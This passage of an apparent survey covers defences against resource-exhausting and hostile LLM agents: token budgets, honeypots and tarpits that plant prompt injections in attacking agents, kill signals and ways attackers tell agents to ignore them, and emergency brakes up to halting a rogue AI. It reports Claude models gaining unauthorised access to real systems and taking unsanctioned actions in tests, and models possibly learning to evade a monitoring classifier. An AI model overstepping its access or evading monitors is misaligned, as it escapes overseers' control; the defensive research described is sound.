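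The three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues stress that rejecting attacks early avoids running the slow last stage, but a legitimate prompt has to pass all three. Every legitimate user would therefore wait almost 1.8 seconds longer, unless the operator lets the main model start before the stages finish.

The F1 scores don't measure how many honest prompts SHIELD would block. Sivaroopan and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it produced no false alarms among 100 validation prompts, but a sample that small could miss a true rate of 3%. The last stage is more concerning because, after automatic tuning against AutoDoS, its instructions were to classify a prompt as malicious if it asked for about seven or more responses and emphasised detailed explanations. A teacher's request for ten exam questions with worked solutions would fit that description.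 The examples from the database help somewhat. In one case, they led the model to accept a simple mathematics question that the harm filter had rejected for requesting a "detailed solution".

When an attack gets through and causes an unusually long answer, SHIELD tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the main model to find the part responsible, then adds that part to the database. If the attack is a new kind, SHIELD also revises the last stage's instructions. Unlike PD3F's scores, this protects all users from a repeat, but each new kind of attack may succeed at least once.

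No one can say which of RecurrentDetector, PD3F and SHIELD is best, because their tests used different attacks and measures. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues consider the lack of a standard evaluation a fundamental limitation of the field.

### Failing open and failing closed

A screening model is itself a language model, so an attacker may be able to overload it too. The operator has to decide in advance what happens to a request the screen can't finish checking. If the system fails open, it lets the request through unchecked, so an attacker can get past the screen by overloading it. If the system fails closed, it refuses the request, which keeps the attacker from reaching the main model but causes an outage if the screen is down for everybody.

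Whether to fail open or closed depends on whether the screen has failed on one request or broken down entirely. SHIELD gives its screening model a small token budget, and Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest treating a prompt that exhausts it as suspicious and setting it aside for review. This fails closed but affects only one user. If the whole screening system breaks down, a public chatbot could keep answering with a much lower output cap, because one unchecked answer of 500 tokens does little harm. There is more reason to stop an agent that can spend money or delete files.

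### Budgets that an agent can't renew

Chen and colleagues' framework, Bounded Autonomy, relies mainly on token accounting. It gives an agent a fixed number of tokens for each part of its task, and a program outside the agent, called the host, tracks how many it uses. The agent can't raise its own limit, which also matters if the agent itself misbehaves.

Before work starts, the host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent may plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the result against the business's records, for example to see whether a refund went through. The host unlocks the next subtask only after this check. Each new subtask starts with a short summary instead of the full history, which keeps padding from an earlier tool result out of later calls.

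Each subtask gets its budget once:

$$B = \big\lceil 1.02 \times \max(\hat Y,\, q_1) \big\rceil$$

Here $q_1$ is the most that the first model call could use, and $\hat Y$ is an estimate of what a demanding subtask needs. Chen and colleagues calculated $\hat Y$ by recording ordinary runs, taking the 95th percentile of the largest subtask in each, and adjusting the result using held-out tasks. Restarting, replanning or renaming a subtask doesn't give it a new budget. But because $\hat Y$ is the same for every subtask in a field such as retail, easy subtasks get more than they need, and an attacker can waste the difference.

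Every model and tool call passes through a part of the host called the gateway. Before a model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the input and the longest permitted reply. With 5,000 input tokens and a cap of 16,000, it reserves 21,000. If the reply turns out to be 500 tokens long, the call costs 5,500 and the gateway returns 15,500 to the subtask. At every moment, the accounts satisfy

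$$H = S + P + A_{subtasks} + A_{free} + A_{recovery}$$

where $H$ is the limit for the whole task, $S$ the tokens spent, $P$ those reserved for calls in progress, and the three $A$ terms the unspent tokens in the subtasks' accounts, the general pool and the recovery pool. No term can be negative, so $S$ can never exceed $H$. The gateway also limits the size of tool results and the number of calls, and it suspends a subtask that keeps repeating the same call or error without making progress.

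A suspended subtask can draw on the recovery pool, which holds 10% of $H$ and allows at most three attempts per task. The host gives the agent a fresh context with only verified facts. Nothing refills the pool, because otherwise an attacker could cause interruptions to get more tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 simulated customer service tasks in areas such as airlines, telecoms and banking. The baseline agent worked through the same subtasks without the host's controls. With no attack, the Qwen model completed 76% of the tasks with or without the controls, using almost the same number of tokens. The table gives Qwen's results under the strongest version of each attack.

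| Attack | Tokens per task, baseline | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Reduction | Tasks completed, baseline → Bounded Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool output (512 KiB) | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Persistent context (up to four additions of 128 KiB) | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% → 43% |
| Repeated errors (four false timeouts) | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% → 48% |

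The large saving on oversized outputs is convincing, and the saving was about 74% with a DeepSeek model in the same test. But the baseline lacked the gateway's limit on the size of tool results, and that limit alone might explain much of the saving. The error attack was too mild to show much, since four timeouts raised the baseline's token use only about a fifth above normal.

Persistent context is the most difficult case. The defended agent used fewer tokens but failed more often, so with the defence at that strength it needed about 495,000 tokens per completed task, compared with 482,000 for the baseline.

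Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the recovery pool raised the agent's task completion rate from 21% to 58% under persistent context, from 23% to 64% under oversized outputs and from 31% to 55% under repeated errors. Without the pool, a budget therefore has the same drawback as a hard spending cap. Recovery used between 19% and 39% of the pool on average, so the reserve was large enough for these attacks.

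Spending is guaranteed to stay below $H$ only if nobody has tampered with the host or the gateway and the agent has no password or key that lets it reach a model or tool directly. The model provider must also enforce the output cap and report token use correctly. If a reported cost exceeds the reservation, the gateway ends the task, but the tokens have already been used. The business must also have trustworthy records that show whether each subtask is complete.

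Customer service meets these conditions fairly well, since orders and refunds leave a record and the same kinds of task come up every day. Even there, Chen and colleagues had to collect ordinary runs separately for each model and each field, 354 training tasks in all. Open-ended research meets the conditions much less well, because no database shows when a question has been answered and last week's token use may not predict this week's.

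## Traps that waste a hostile agent's resources

A defender can't set a token budget for an intruder's agent but can influence what it does next, because the agent plans each step from what the defender's machines send back. Security teams have long influenced intruders with honeypots, decoy systems that look vulnerable and record what intruders do. When the intruder is an agent, a honeypot can also run up the bill for the agent's owner.

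Such a trap works only if the agent reads the bait and believes it is real. The trap must also use up more of the attacker's resources than the defender's, and the agent must not do damage elsewhere in the meantime.

### Mantis and the endless directory tree

An early example is Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) presented in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. It runs decoy services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in, next to the real ones. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds instructions to the reply, a technique called prompt injection. A normal terminal or browser doesn't show people the added text, but the agent sees it in the raw reply. Waiting for a break-in gives Mantis evidence of bad intent, and Pasquini and colleagues found that agents were easier to steer once they seemed to be making progress.

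The instructions either trick the agent into giving the defender control of the attacker's machine or lead it into a tarpit, a file server with an endless tree of fake directories. Whenever the agent opens a directory, the server generates subdirectories with tempting names and repeats the hint that valuable data lies further down. In the tests, agents inside the tarpit never turned back.

Pasquini and colleagues first tried to waste the agent's resources with large fake files. This was unreliable because the agent had to leave the server to read them and sometimes moved on to something else. Listing thousands of directories at once worked better. If each line takes about 30 tokens, some 4,000 lines nearly fill a 128,000-token context.

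The main tests used three open-source attack agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three practice machines rated "very easy". Easy machines make it harder for a trap to work, because the agent may find the real weakness first. Without a defence, the agents took over the machine in 6 to 10 of 10 runs, depending on the combination. With the tarpit, they succeeded in at most 1 of 10 runs, and the tarpit held them until the end in 9 or 10. Each attack could last only 30 rounds, so the tests don't show how long an agent would have stayed.

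Pasquini and colleagues also measured how much the attacker spent on GPT-4o during the first ten rounds in the tarpit. The cost rose with the number of directories and depended on how the agent handled its history. An agent that copied recent results into every prompt cost more than one that summarised them, and an agent that cut off long results was especially cheap. The sums were probably small. At $3 per million input tokens, ten calls that each fill a 128,000-token context cost less than $4, and reaching $100 takes about 260 such calls.

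### Newer agents and fixed lures

Later models were harder to distract. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 fixed lures, using six tactics from *Cloak, Honey, Trap* by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025). The lures included false reports of vulnerabilities, an order to declare the site secure, and a suggestion to run a command with enormous output. Across six newer models and all six tactics, the lures influenced an average of fewer than four of 20 steps.

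The lures also failed to prevent break-ins. Four attacking models each tried to break into 15 web applications with known flaws. They succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings without a defence and in 29 with all 13 lures in place. Eight lures had no visible effect, and the other five each wasted one or two of the agent's actions. Many didn't fit what the agent was investigating, and others were easy to disprove. For example, one lure was a false claim that a certain account had a weak password, meant to start a long run of guesses. The agent checked the list of accounts, found no such user and moved on.

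These lures were mostly comments in web pages, so the experiment didn't retest Mantis's directory tree, which an agent enters only after breaking into a decoy. But it suggests that a fixed lure is unlikely to divert an agent that has a better lead.

AgentSnare generates its decoy while the agent explores it. The protected website's replies contain hints about a remote login, which leads to a fake computer. When the agent asks for something that doesn't exist yet, such as a configuration file, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent seems to be looking for. A separate program records every made-up detail, so the file stays the same if the agent checks it again.

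Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. For each request, a larger model wrote three possible replies, and a simulated attacker reacted to each four times. The reply that most often kept the attacker exploring became a training example.

The table compares AgentSnare with two existing honeypots, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd. Each agent had three attempts per application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt, and one success counted as a break-in.

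| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Pairings with a real break-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed lures | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie (scripted replies) | 15.6% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd (replies from a language model) | 28.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 0 of 60 |

The zero break-in rate is impressive, but only 29 of the 60 pairings had a break-in to prevent. If those 29 were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true break-in rate of up to about 12%.

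Lost tool calls are probably only part of the explanation, because the agents also mistook the decoy for the target. Of their 724 reports of success, 648 relied on evidence that AgentSnare had invented. If lost calls were the only obstacle, an attacker could make up for them by doubling the agent's budget.

### An easier target

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, found a much smaller effect. They built a web application with one real flaw and placed a fake entry point beside it. The fake entry point adapts its replies to the agent's behaviour and eventually asks for an API key, to get the agent to send the attacker's own. They tested eight attack agents on two models each, with three runs per combination. The trap reduced successful attacks from 46 to 38 of 48 runs (95.8% to 79.2%).

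CAI and PentestAgent account for six of the eight prevented successes. They were also the only agents that gave away a key, in 9 of the 48 runs. Three other agents, all running on Claude models, recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused.

The two studies differ in many ways, so no single cause can explain the gap. One likely reason is that AgentTrap's real flaw was easier to exploit. Nearly every undefended run succeeded in AgentTrap, while AgentSnare's attackers failed in more than half of the pairings even with three attempts. An agent that quickly finds a way in has little reason to explore a decoy. Mantis also did well on easy targets, but it faced 2024 models and its decoys were easier to break into than the targets.

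AgentTrap also didn't always waste the most of the attacker's resources. Wang, Yu and Sun found that a simple decoy with a fixed reply effectively increased the agents' token use and running time, although it prevented only two successes.

### Moving the intruder to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap leave the real target within reach and depend on the agent preferring the bait. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) removes the agent's choice between the two. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, predicts where an attacker would strike and plans fake pages and passwords. During an attack, a fixed program monitors each visitor's requests. When a visitor touches a decoy or attacks one of the predicted weak spots, the program sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so a working exploit damages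 only the copy.

With Opus 4.8 as the attacker, break-ins fell from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. The other attacker was ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions in summer 2026. Its break-ins fell from 20 of 40 tasks to none in 31 valid runs, and from 15 to none on 20 new tasks. In 26 of the protected runs, ARTEX's exploit worked, but only on the copy. The program typically identified ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in less than half a minute.

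This design wastes the attacker's time almost as a side effect. The program delays fake answers by two to four seconds, and ARTEX sent most of its requests to the copy. But Roh and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of blocking the visitor as soon as the program identifies an attack. Blocking needs no copy, but it alerts the attacker, who can then try again from another address. The copy has a similar weakness, because an attacker who changes address for any other reason starts over as an unknown visitor.

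### Signals that tell an agent to stop

An external kill signal is text meant to end the attack instead of prolonging it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) built the KILLBENCH benchmark to test such signals, and they later expanded it to cover 2026 models. Agents carry out harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, on purpose-built websites. The second page each agent visits contains the signal.

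The researchers tried four signals. Three are a handwritten order to stop, a notice citing laws against computer crime, and a string of optimised gibberish. The fourth, AutoGuard, is a text that a search program selected for how well it convinces agents that their task is illegitimate.

Some agents refuse the task before they see the signal, so the main measure leaves those runs out:

$$K_{cond} = \frac{K}{1 - I}$$

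$K$ is the share of all runs in which the agent stops on first reading the signal, before doing any harm, and $I$ is the share in which it refuses earlier. The second column of the table gives the average of $K_{cond}$ over 13 combinations of model and agent type. The other two columns are for GPT-5.2 only, and the third column gives $K$ itself.

| Signal | Hostile agents stopped, average | Hostile agents stopped, GPT-5.2 | Legitimate tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
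|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.7% |
| Order to stop | 46.3% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised gibberish | 3.7% | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard stopped 98% of attacks by an agent that ran on Grok-4.3 and could see images. But averaged over all signals, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46% of cases and Gemma 4, an open model from Google, in only 9%. An attacker can also tell the agent in its standing instructions to ignore such signals, which cut AutoGuard's average to 16% and that of the order to stop to 8%. A model stripped of its safety training still obeyed AutoGuard 39% of the time, but it almost always ignored the legal notice.

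Every signal also disrupted legitimate agents. Suppose 1,000 agents running on GPT-5.2 visit a site and 10 of them are hostile. At the rates in the table, AutoGuard would stop about 5 hostile agents and prevent the 990 legitimate ones from completing roughly 560 tasks they would otherwise have completed. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the signal only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads. This would spare many legitimate agents, but it would still disrupt those that need to use these pages.

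The rates also apply only to agents that read the signal. If only half of the hostile agents load the page with the signal, the share stopped is half as large. Each model went through the tests only once, so small differences between signals mean little.

### Will the agent find the bait?

AgentSnare plants hints as bait in page comments, technical headers, error pages and the file that lists which parts of a site search engines should avoid, so an agent that explores the site is likely to come across one. But an agent that already knows the flaw may go straight to it and see very little of the bait.

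Roh and colleagues' program depends less on bait, because it can also recognise an attack on a predicted weak spot. Such an attack triggered the defence in 28 of 51 valid runs against ARTEX. But for the main set of tasks, only 22 of 39 plans correctly predicted the vulnerable part of the application. In the other cases, the defence depended on the agent trying something else first. ARTEX usually did, though in one run it sent 31,409 requests to a page that didn't exist before it opened a decoy.

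### Will it recognise the trap?

An attacker can warn the agent about traps. The attack agent Rouxii (Cordeiro and Mongardini, 2026) looks for honeypots when it first surveys a network. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), it correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19% without them. Such clues are easy to collect because anyone can download and study an open-source honeypot.

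A decoy invented during the attack gives the attacker fewer signs that it is fake. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran Rouxii on GPT-5.4 against AgentSnare, it still spent 39.6% of its calls on the decoy. It broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three without the defence. The warning did make Rouxii more careful about what it believed. Invented evidence was the basis for 78% of its success reports, compared with 97% for an ordinary agent on the same model.

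Agents may also recognise one trap and still be fooled by another. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and five of those reports described another item as a decoy.

An attacker doesn't need to be certain, though. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) treat traps as a budgeting problem. Before each attack, their agent gives every machine it could target a score:

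$$s = bV - (1-b)P - \mu c$$

Here $b$ is how genuine the machine looks, from 0 to 1, $V$ is the severity of its vulnerability, $P$ is a penalty for entering a honeypot and $c$ is the money already spent on it. The factor $\mu$ rises when the agent spends too fast. The agent attacks the machine with the highest score, so a machine that keeps costing money without a result drops down the list.

After breaking in, the agent checks whether the machine behaves like a real computer and can send data to a server the attacker controls. In a test network with 8 honeypots and 12 real machines, this check cut the average loss per honeypot entered from $0.50 to $0.042. With a total budget of $5, the agent broke into an average of 3.7 of the four real machines it was capable of breaking into, compared with 2.3 when it chose targets at random.

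The saving is probably overstated, because the researchers set up the network so that every honeypot blocked outgoing connections and every real machine allowed them. Honeypots often block such connections to keep intruders from using them against other people, and this reveals that they are honeypots. But a well-protected real machine may also block them, and the agent would then abandon a real target, which would help the defender.

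### Who loses more?

A fixed tarpit costs its owner very little, since a simple program can invent directory names. Convincing decoys are more expensive because a language model has to write them. AgentSnare used about 134,000 tokens per application attacked, which would cost $0.72 to $3.61 on leading commercial models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead ran their small model on one workstation graphics card, where it handled 32 attacks at once without slowing down.

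Other designs also reduce the defender's cost. *HydraPoT* (Saengtong and Janpuangtong, 2026) describes a honeypot that sends only the more complex commands to an expensive model, which made it 3.7 times cheaper to run. The simpler version of Roh and colleagues' defence cost around $2 per application to plan and didn't need to run a language model during an attack, though the owner still had to keep a copy of the application running.

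The attacker's loss is harder to estimate because the AgentSnare experiments counted calls rather than money. If an agent makes 100 useless calls and its context grows as in the earlier 20-call example, its input totals almost 3 million tokens. At $3 per million, the attacker pays about $9, or about $1 if repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price. A defender who rents a leading model for the decoy could therefore spend more than the attacker, but one who runs their own small model almost certainly spends less.

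Neither sum would deter someone who expects to steal anything valuable. The attacker can also use most of the protections that work for honest companies. A token budget per target limits the loss from any trap, and shortening tool results stops long listings from filling the context. The losses matter more in attacks on thousands of targets at once, where $9 per target adds up. For a single valuable target, the defender mainly gains time and an early warning.

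*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) protects chatbots from people who try to talk them into forbidden answers over several messages. It uses four cooperating agents to delay the attacker and give vague replies. By the researchers' own measure, this consumed about 2.5 times as much of the attackers' resources as other defences did, but the defender has to run all four agents.

### Sponge inputs as bait

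None of these traps uses a sponge example. A defender could leave one where an intruding agent will read it, but usually doesn't know which model the agent runs on. Sponge examples lost most of their effect on models they weren't made for, and prompts that cause repetition loops transferred only partly to other models.

The gibberish signal in KILLBENCH had the same problem, although it was meant to stop agents rather than keep them busy. Lee and colleagues optimised it on a small Llama model, and it stopped fewer than 9% of attacks in every combination they tested. Even when they removed the differences in both model and software, it stopped only 14%. Tricks that exploit tokenization may not work any better. One of AgentSnare's fixed lures used invisible control characters to garble a version number, and the agent worked out the correct number anyway.

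Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender identify the model from the agent's behaviour and then tailor the injected text to that model. This might work if the model's parameters are public, because the defender can use the model to prepare an input in advance.

Even a perfect sponge input has a limited effect on an agent, because each reply has a maximum length. A reply of 16,384 tokens costs 16 cents at $10 per million tokens. Fifty extra calls that each read 30,000 tokens cost $4.50 at $3 per million, or somewhat more than 45 cents with cached input. Bait that leads the agent to make more calls is therefore likely to waste more money than a sponge input, and it doesn't depend on the model's exact parameters.

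Bait can also waste resources other than tokens. Pasquini and colleagues mention scrambled versions of random passwords, which an agent could spend hours of processor time trying to crack. This may work better than the false claim about an account, because the agent can't quickly find out that the effort is pointless. But the bait has to look relevant to the attack, and the agent can still give up after a set time.

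### Damage in the meantime

A trapped agent may still be dangerous. In the AgentSnare tests, agents sent about half of their calls somewhere other than the decoy, many of them to the real application. An attacker can also run several agents at once, so trapping one leaves the others free. In Roh and colleagues' design, the danger comes from requests that arrive before the program identifies the attacker. In one of its five successes, Opus 4.8 obtained the real secret before the switch to the copy.

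Cordeiro and Mongardini showed that an attacker who recognises a honeypot may be able to turn it against its owner. They disabled one honeypot while its monitoring still reported it as running, and made a second honeypot report false information about the attack. A defender who relied on either would be worse informed than one with no honeypot.

### Crawler mazes and honest visitors

Website owners use similar traps against crawlers, programs that copy sites page by page, often to collect training data for AI. A maze generates pages whose links lead only to more generated pages. Wang, Zhao and colleagues cite Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth and a program called Nepenthes as examples. An ordinary crawler loses little more than time and bandwidth, but the operator of an agent that reads each page with a language model also pays for the tokens. At $3 per million tokens, a thousand pages of 2,000 tokens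 cost $6. Limiting the number of pages the agent reads per site is enough to contain the loss.

A maze could also trap search engine crawlers. A site can prevent this for crawlers that follow its rules by listing the maze among the pages to avoid. This may not protect an assistant that fetches pages for a single user, because it may not check those rules.

Mantis reduces the risk to honest visitors by acting only after someone breaks into a decoy. Roh and colleagues tested their defence with a harmless crawler 117 times. The program flagged it as suspicious twice and never sent it to the copy. But the crawler only followed links, whereas real customers also log in, search and upload files. The program never returns a visitor to the real site, so a customer sent to the copy by mistake might place orders that never reach the shop.

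### Legal limits

Taking control of the attacker's machine is the response with the most legal risk. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems of hacking back, and tested it only in closed environments. Laws against unauthorised access, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally make no exception for victims. The machine may also belong to someone else, since intruders often work from computers they have hijacked. Tricking an agent into sending an API key, as AgentTrap does, raises similar questions, especially if the defender then uses the key.

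A tarpit on the defender's own computers is safer because the agent comes to it, but if the attacker is using a stolen account, the account's owner may bear the cost. Bait designed to overload the other side's machine is closer to an attack than a slow or useless answer is. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, for example, also covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer, and a court might treat sponge inputs as such acts, particularly if they hit a customer's shopping assistant.

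## Cutting an agent's resources as an emergency brake

An agent can act only while a server runs its model, a program passes on its requests and other systems accept them. Whoever runs the agent, or owns the machines it runs on, can usually stop at least one of these, so they don't need to set traps for it.

Cutting an agent's resources doesn't require its cooperation, because the server, operating system or firewall carries out the order to stop. On Linux, for example, a program can ignore a request to quit, but not the signals that suspend or kill it. Lee and colleagues compare this approach to emergency-stop buttons and the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which also stop a process from outside it. By contrast, a kill signal on a web page works only if the model reads it and complies.

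### From an empty budget to the power switch

The mildest brake is a token budget. When it runs out or the operator cancels it early, the model makes no more decisions. But Chen and colleagues limit tools separately, because a tool can run without using any tokens. If the agent has already started a program that deletes old files, the program keeps deleting them after the budget runs out. The agent also keeps its passwords, so it can carry on as soon as someone adds tokens.

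A throttled agent can still do everything it could do before, only more slowly.

Revoking the agent's credentials or blocking its network access cuts it off from other systems. It can still change files on its own machine, and it can still plan if its model runs there too. If the model runs at an outside provider, revoking the key for that provider also stops the planning. Blocking the network is quicker than revoking credentials, because many access tokens (digital passes, not the tokens a language model processes) stay valid until they expire, often for an hour. The servers that accept them don't check whether the issuer has revoked them.

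Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to keep the keys outside the environment where the agent runs, so the agent also has no copy to use elsewhere. Agents have sometimes worked around restrictions, so cutting one route while the agent keeps running is riskier than cutting every route.

Suspending the process goes further, because the operating system stops giving the agent's program processor time. Its memory stays intact, so investigators can examine it and the operator can resume the work later. Programs that the agent started earlier may keep running unless the operator suspends the whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one), and even that doesn't stop jobs on other people's machines.

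Switching off the power stops every program on the machine, including those the operator doesn't know about. It also erases the working memory and interrupts anyone else who uses the machine. Large services often start a replacement automatically when a machine goes offline, so the operator also has to cancel the job, or the agent may be running again within a minute.

### What 13 more steps are worth

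A token budget only loosely limits the number of actions an agent can take. Suppose an agent has 200,000 tokens left and uses 15,000 per step. It can take 13 more steps. If its context grows so that each step uses 500 more tokens than the last, it can take only 11. If it switches to steps of 2,000 tokens, it can take 100.

An agent limited to 13 more steps can still do damage that takes only one, such as deleting a database, publishing a password or starting a script that emails every customer. A budget helps more when the harm takes many steps or comes late. If the agent would otherwise take 40 more steps, and the harmful step is equally likely to be any of them, stopping the agent after 13 prevents the harm in about two-thirds of cases.

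To stop a single harmful step, the operator has to check it before it runs. Anthropic has built a classifier that does this in its security tests, looking for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a check can stop only the kinds of action it can recognise.

### Throttling buys time for someone to react

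An agent that takes 60 actions a minute needs 30 seconds for a harm that consists of 30 actions. At 6 actions a minute, it needs 5 minutes. In general, if the harm takes $N$ actions, the agent takes $r$ actions a minute and someone stops it after $T$ minutes, the number of harmful actions it completes is

$$\min(N,\; rT)$$

Someone who reacts in 2 minutes stops the throttled agent after 12 of the 30 actions, but by then the unthrottled agent has completed them all. Someone who takes 5 minutes or more is too late in both cases. If the person needs an hour to respond, the agent could take at most one action every 4 minutes for them to be able to prevent half of the harm, and few agents would be useful at that speed.

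People can take much longer than an hour to react. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company learned only in August that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant records. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Making a 30-action harm last those seven months would have meant throttling the agent to about one action a week.

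Throttling therefore needs an automatic alarm, such as one that suspends the agent when its use of computing power leaves the normal range. Another option is modeled on a dead-man's control, which stops a machine unless someone keeps holding it down. An agent's permission to run could expire every few minutes unless a person renews it. At 6 actions a minute and 10 minutes per renewal, the agent can take at most 60 actions without anyone watching. This is safe but requires someone to keep watching, and people who renew a permission all day may stop looking at what they are approving.

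One action can delete a single record or a million, so a limit on records deleted, money spent or data sent protects better than a limit on the number of actions. It also doesn't slow harmless work, such as reading documents.

### Slowing or stopping

Stopping an agent on a false alarm can waste useful work, although a recovery pool like the one Chen and colleagues use may save some of it. Slowing the agent avoids this loss and lets the operator watch what it does next, which can help if it isn't clear whether the agent is malfunctioning or just doing something unusual.

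The need for evidence is a weaker reason to let an agent keep running. An operator who stores records of every step where the agent can't access them loses little evidence by stopping it. Anthropic, for example, could search for incidents months later because it had stored the transcripts. A suspended process also keeps its memory.

More seriously, a sudden stop can leave an action half finished. A shop's agent may have charged a customer but not yet placed the order, or installed an update on only half of the company's servers. A database can usually undo an incomplete change automatically, but no one can take back an email or easily reverse a bank transfer. Other systems waiting for the agent may also repeat their requests when they get no reply, which adds load elsewhere. Slowing the agent causes some of the same problems. An agent that normally locks a customer's record for 2 seconds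 may lock it for 20 seconds at a tenth of the speed, and other programs may give up waiting.

Copies of an agent weaken both measures. If 50 copies each take 6 actions a minute, they take 300 together, five times as many as one unthrottled agent. A limit has to apply to the combined actions of all copies under the same account, and an order to stop has to reach every copy.

Whether to stop an agent depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is doing harm, $H$ the harm still to come and $C$ the cost of stopping a harmless agent. Stopping is the better choice if

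$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a false alarm costs $50 and the harm would cost $10,000, the operator should stop the agent once the probability of harm reaches 0.5%. If other systems depend on the agent and a false alarm costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 33%. Suspension is usually the best first response because most of the work can resume afterwards, which lowers the cost of a false alarm, $C$. Throttling makes sense when even a short stop would be expensive or harm seems very unlikely.

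### Suspensions at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic used several of these brakes in 2026. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another incident on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had enabled internet access on purpose in that case, and that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests.

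In response, Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. By August 31 it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some high-risk training environments still needed human review.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes further cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and calls their effect on the world minimal. Two days later, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

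These measures show that a company can withdraw a resource from a whole class of agents without stopping its other work. But they came after the unintended actions, so they could only prevent further ones. They also caused fairly little disruption, because tests can wait a few weeks, unlike the work of an agent that answers customers.

If a model scores badly during training whenever a classifier ends its task, it may learn to evade the classifier rather than to behave well. Anthropic modified the version of the brake it uses in training to avoid rewarding such evasion.

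### Copies beyond the operator's reach

An operator can suspend only what runs on machines it controls. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) asked what governments would need to stop dangerous AI more widely. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the risks of advanced AI. They consider computing power the main point of intervention, because governments could limit access to advanced chips, monitor their use or shut them off. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, restricting further training is no longer enough, and governments also have to restrict inference.

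Barnett and colleagues rate how close each measure is to practical use. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and imposing controls there, such as kill switches for chips, all get the top rating, meaning there is no technological obstacle. Controls built into chips, software controls and limits on consumer computers get the lowest, meaning there are no working prototypes. Most of the plans they compare depend on at least some measures with the lowest rating. They call the ratings preliminary, and a high rating doesn't mean that governments would agree to act.

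How easily an AI can be shut down in an emergency depends on where it is running. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres, although these must first be identified, for example by tracing its internet address. If it has spread to large numbers of personal computers, they doubt that a shutdown is technically feasible. They also suggest depriving such a system of resources by having cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms check who their customers are. This would slow its spread without anyone having to find every copy.

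In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. One option is to destroy electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space, but covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, and the damage to power grids could be enormous. Another option is to shut down the servers at the top of the internet's address system, but this would take about a day to take full effect, and an AI could get around it by using numerical addresses.

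Vermeer's third option is a resource exhaustion attack using "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the AI. Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools, including these, are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. The vermin would have to be as good as the AI at breaking into computers and adapt fast enough to survive its countermeasures. Ideally, they would have their own kill switch, but the AI might discover it and use it against them.

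### Overloading or stalling one's own agent

An operator could try the same thing on a smaller scale by feeding its own agent a sponge input, such as a prompt that causes a repetition loop. The following assessment is inferred from attack experiments, which did not test these inputs as brakes.

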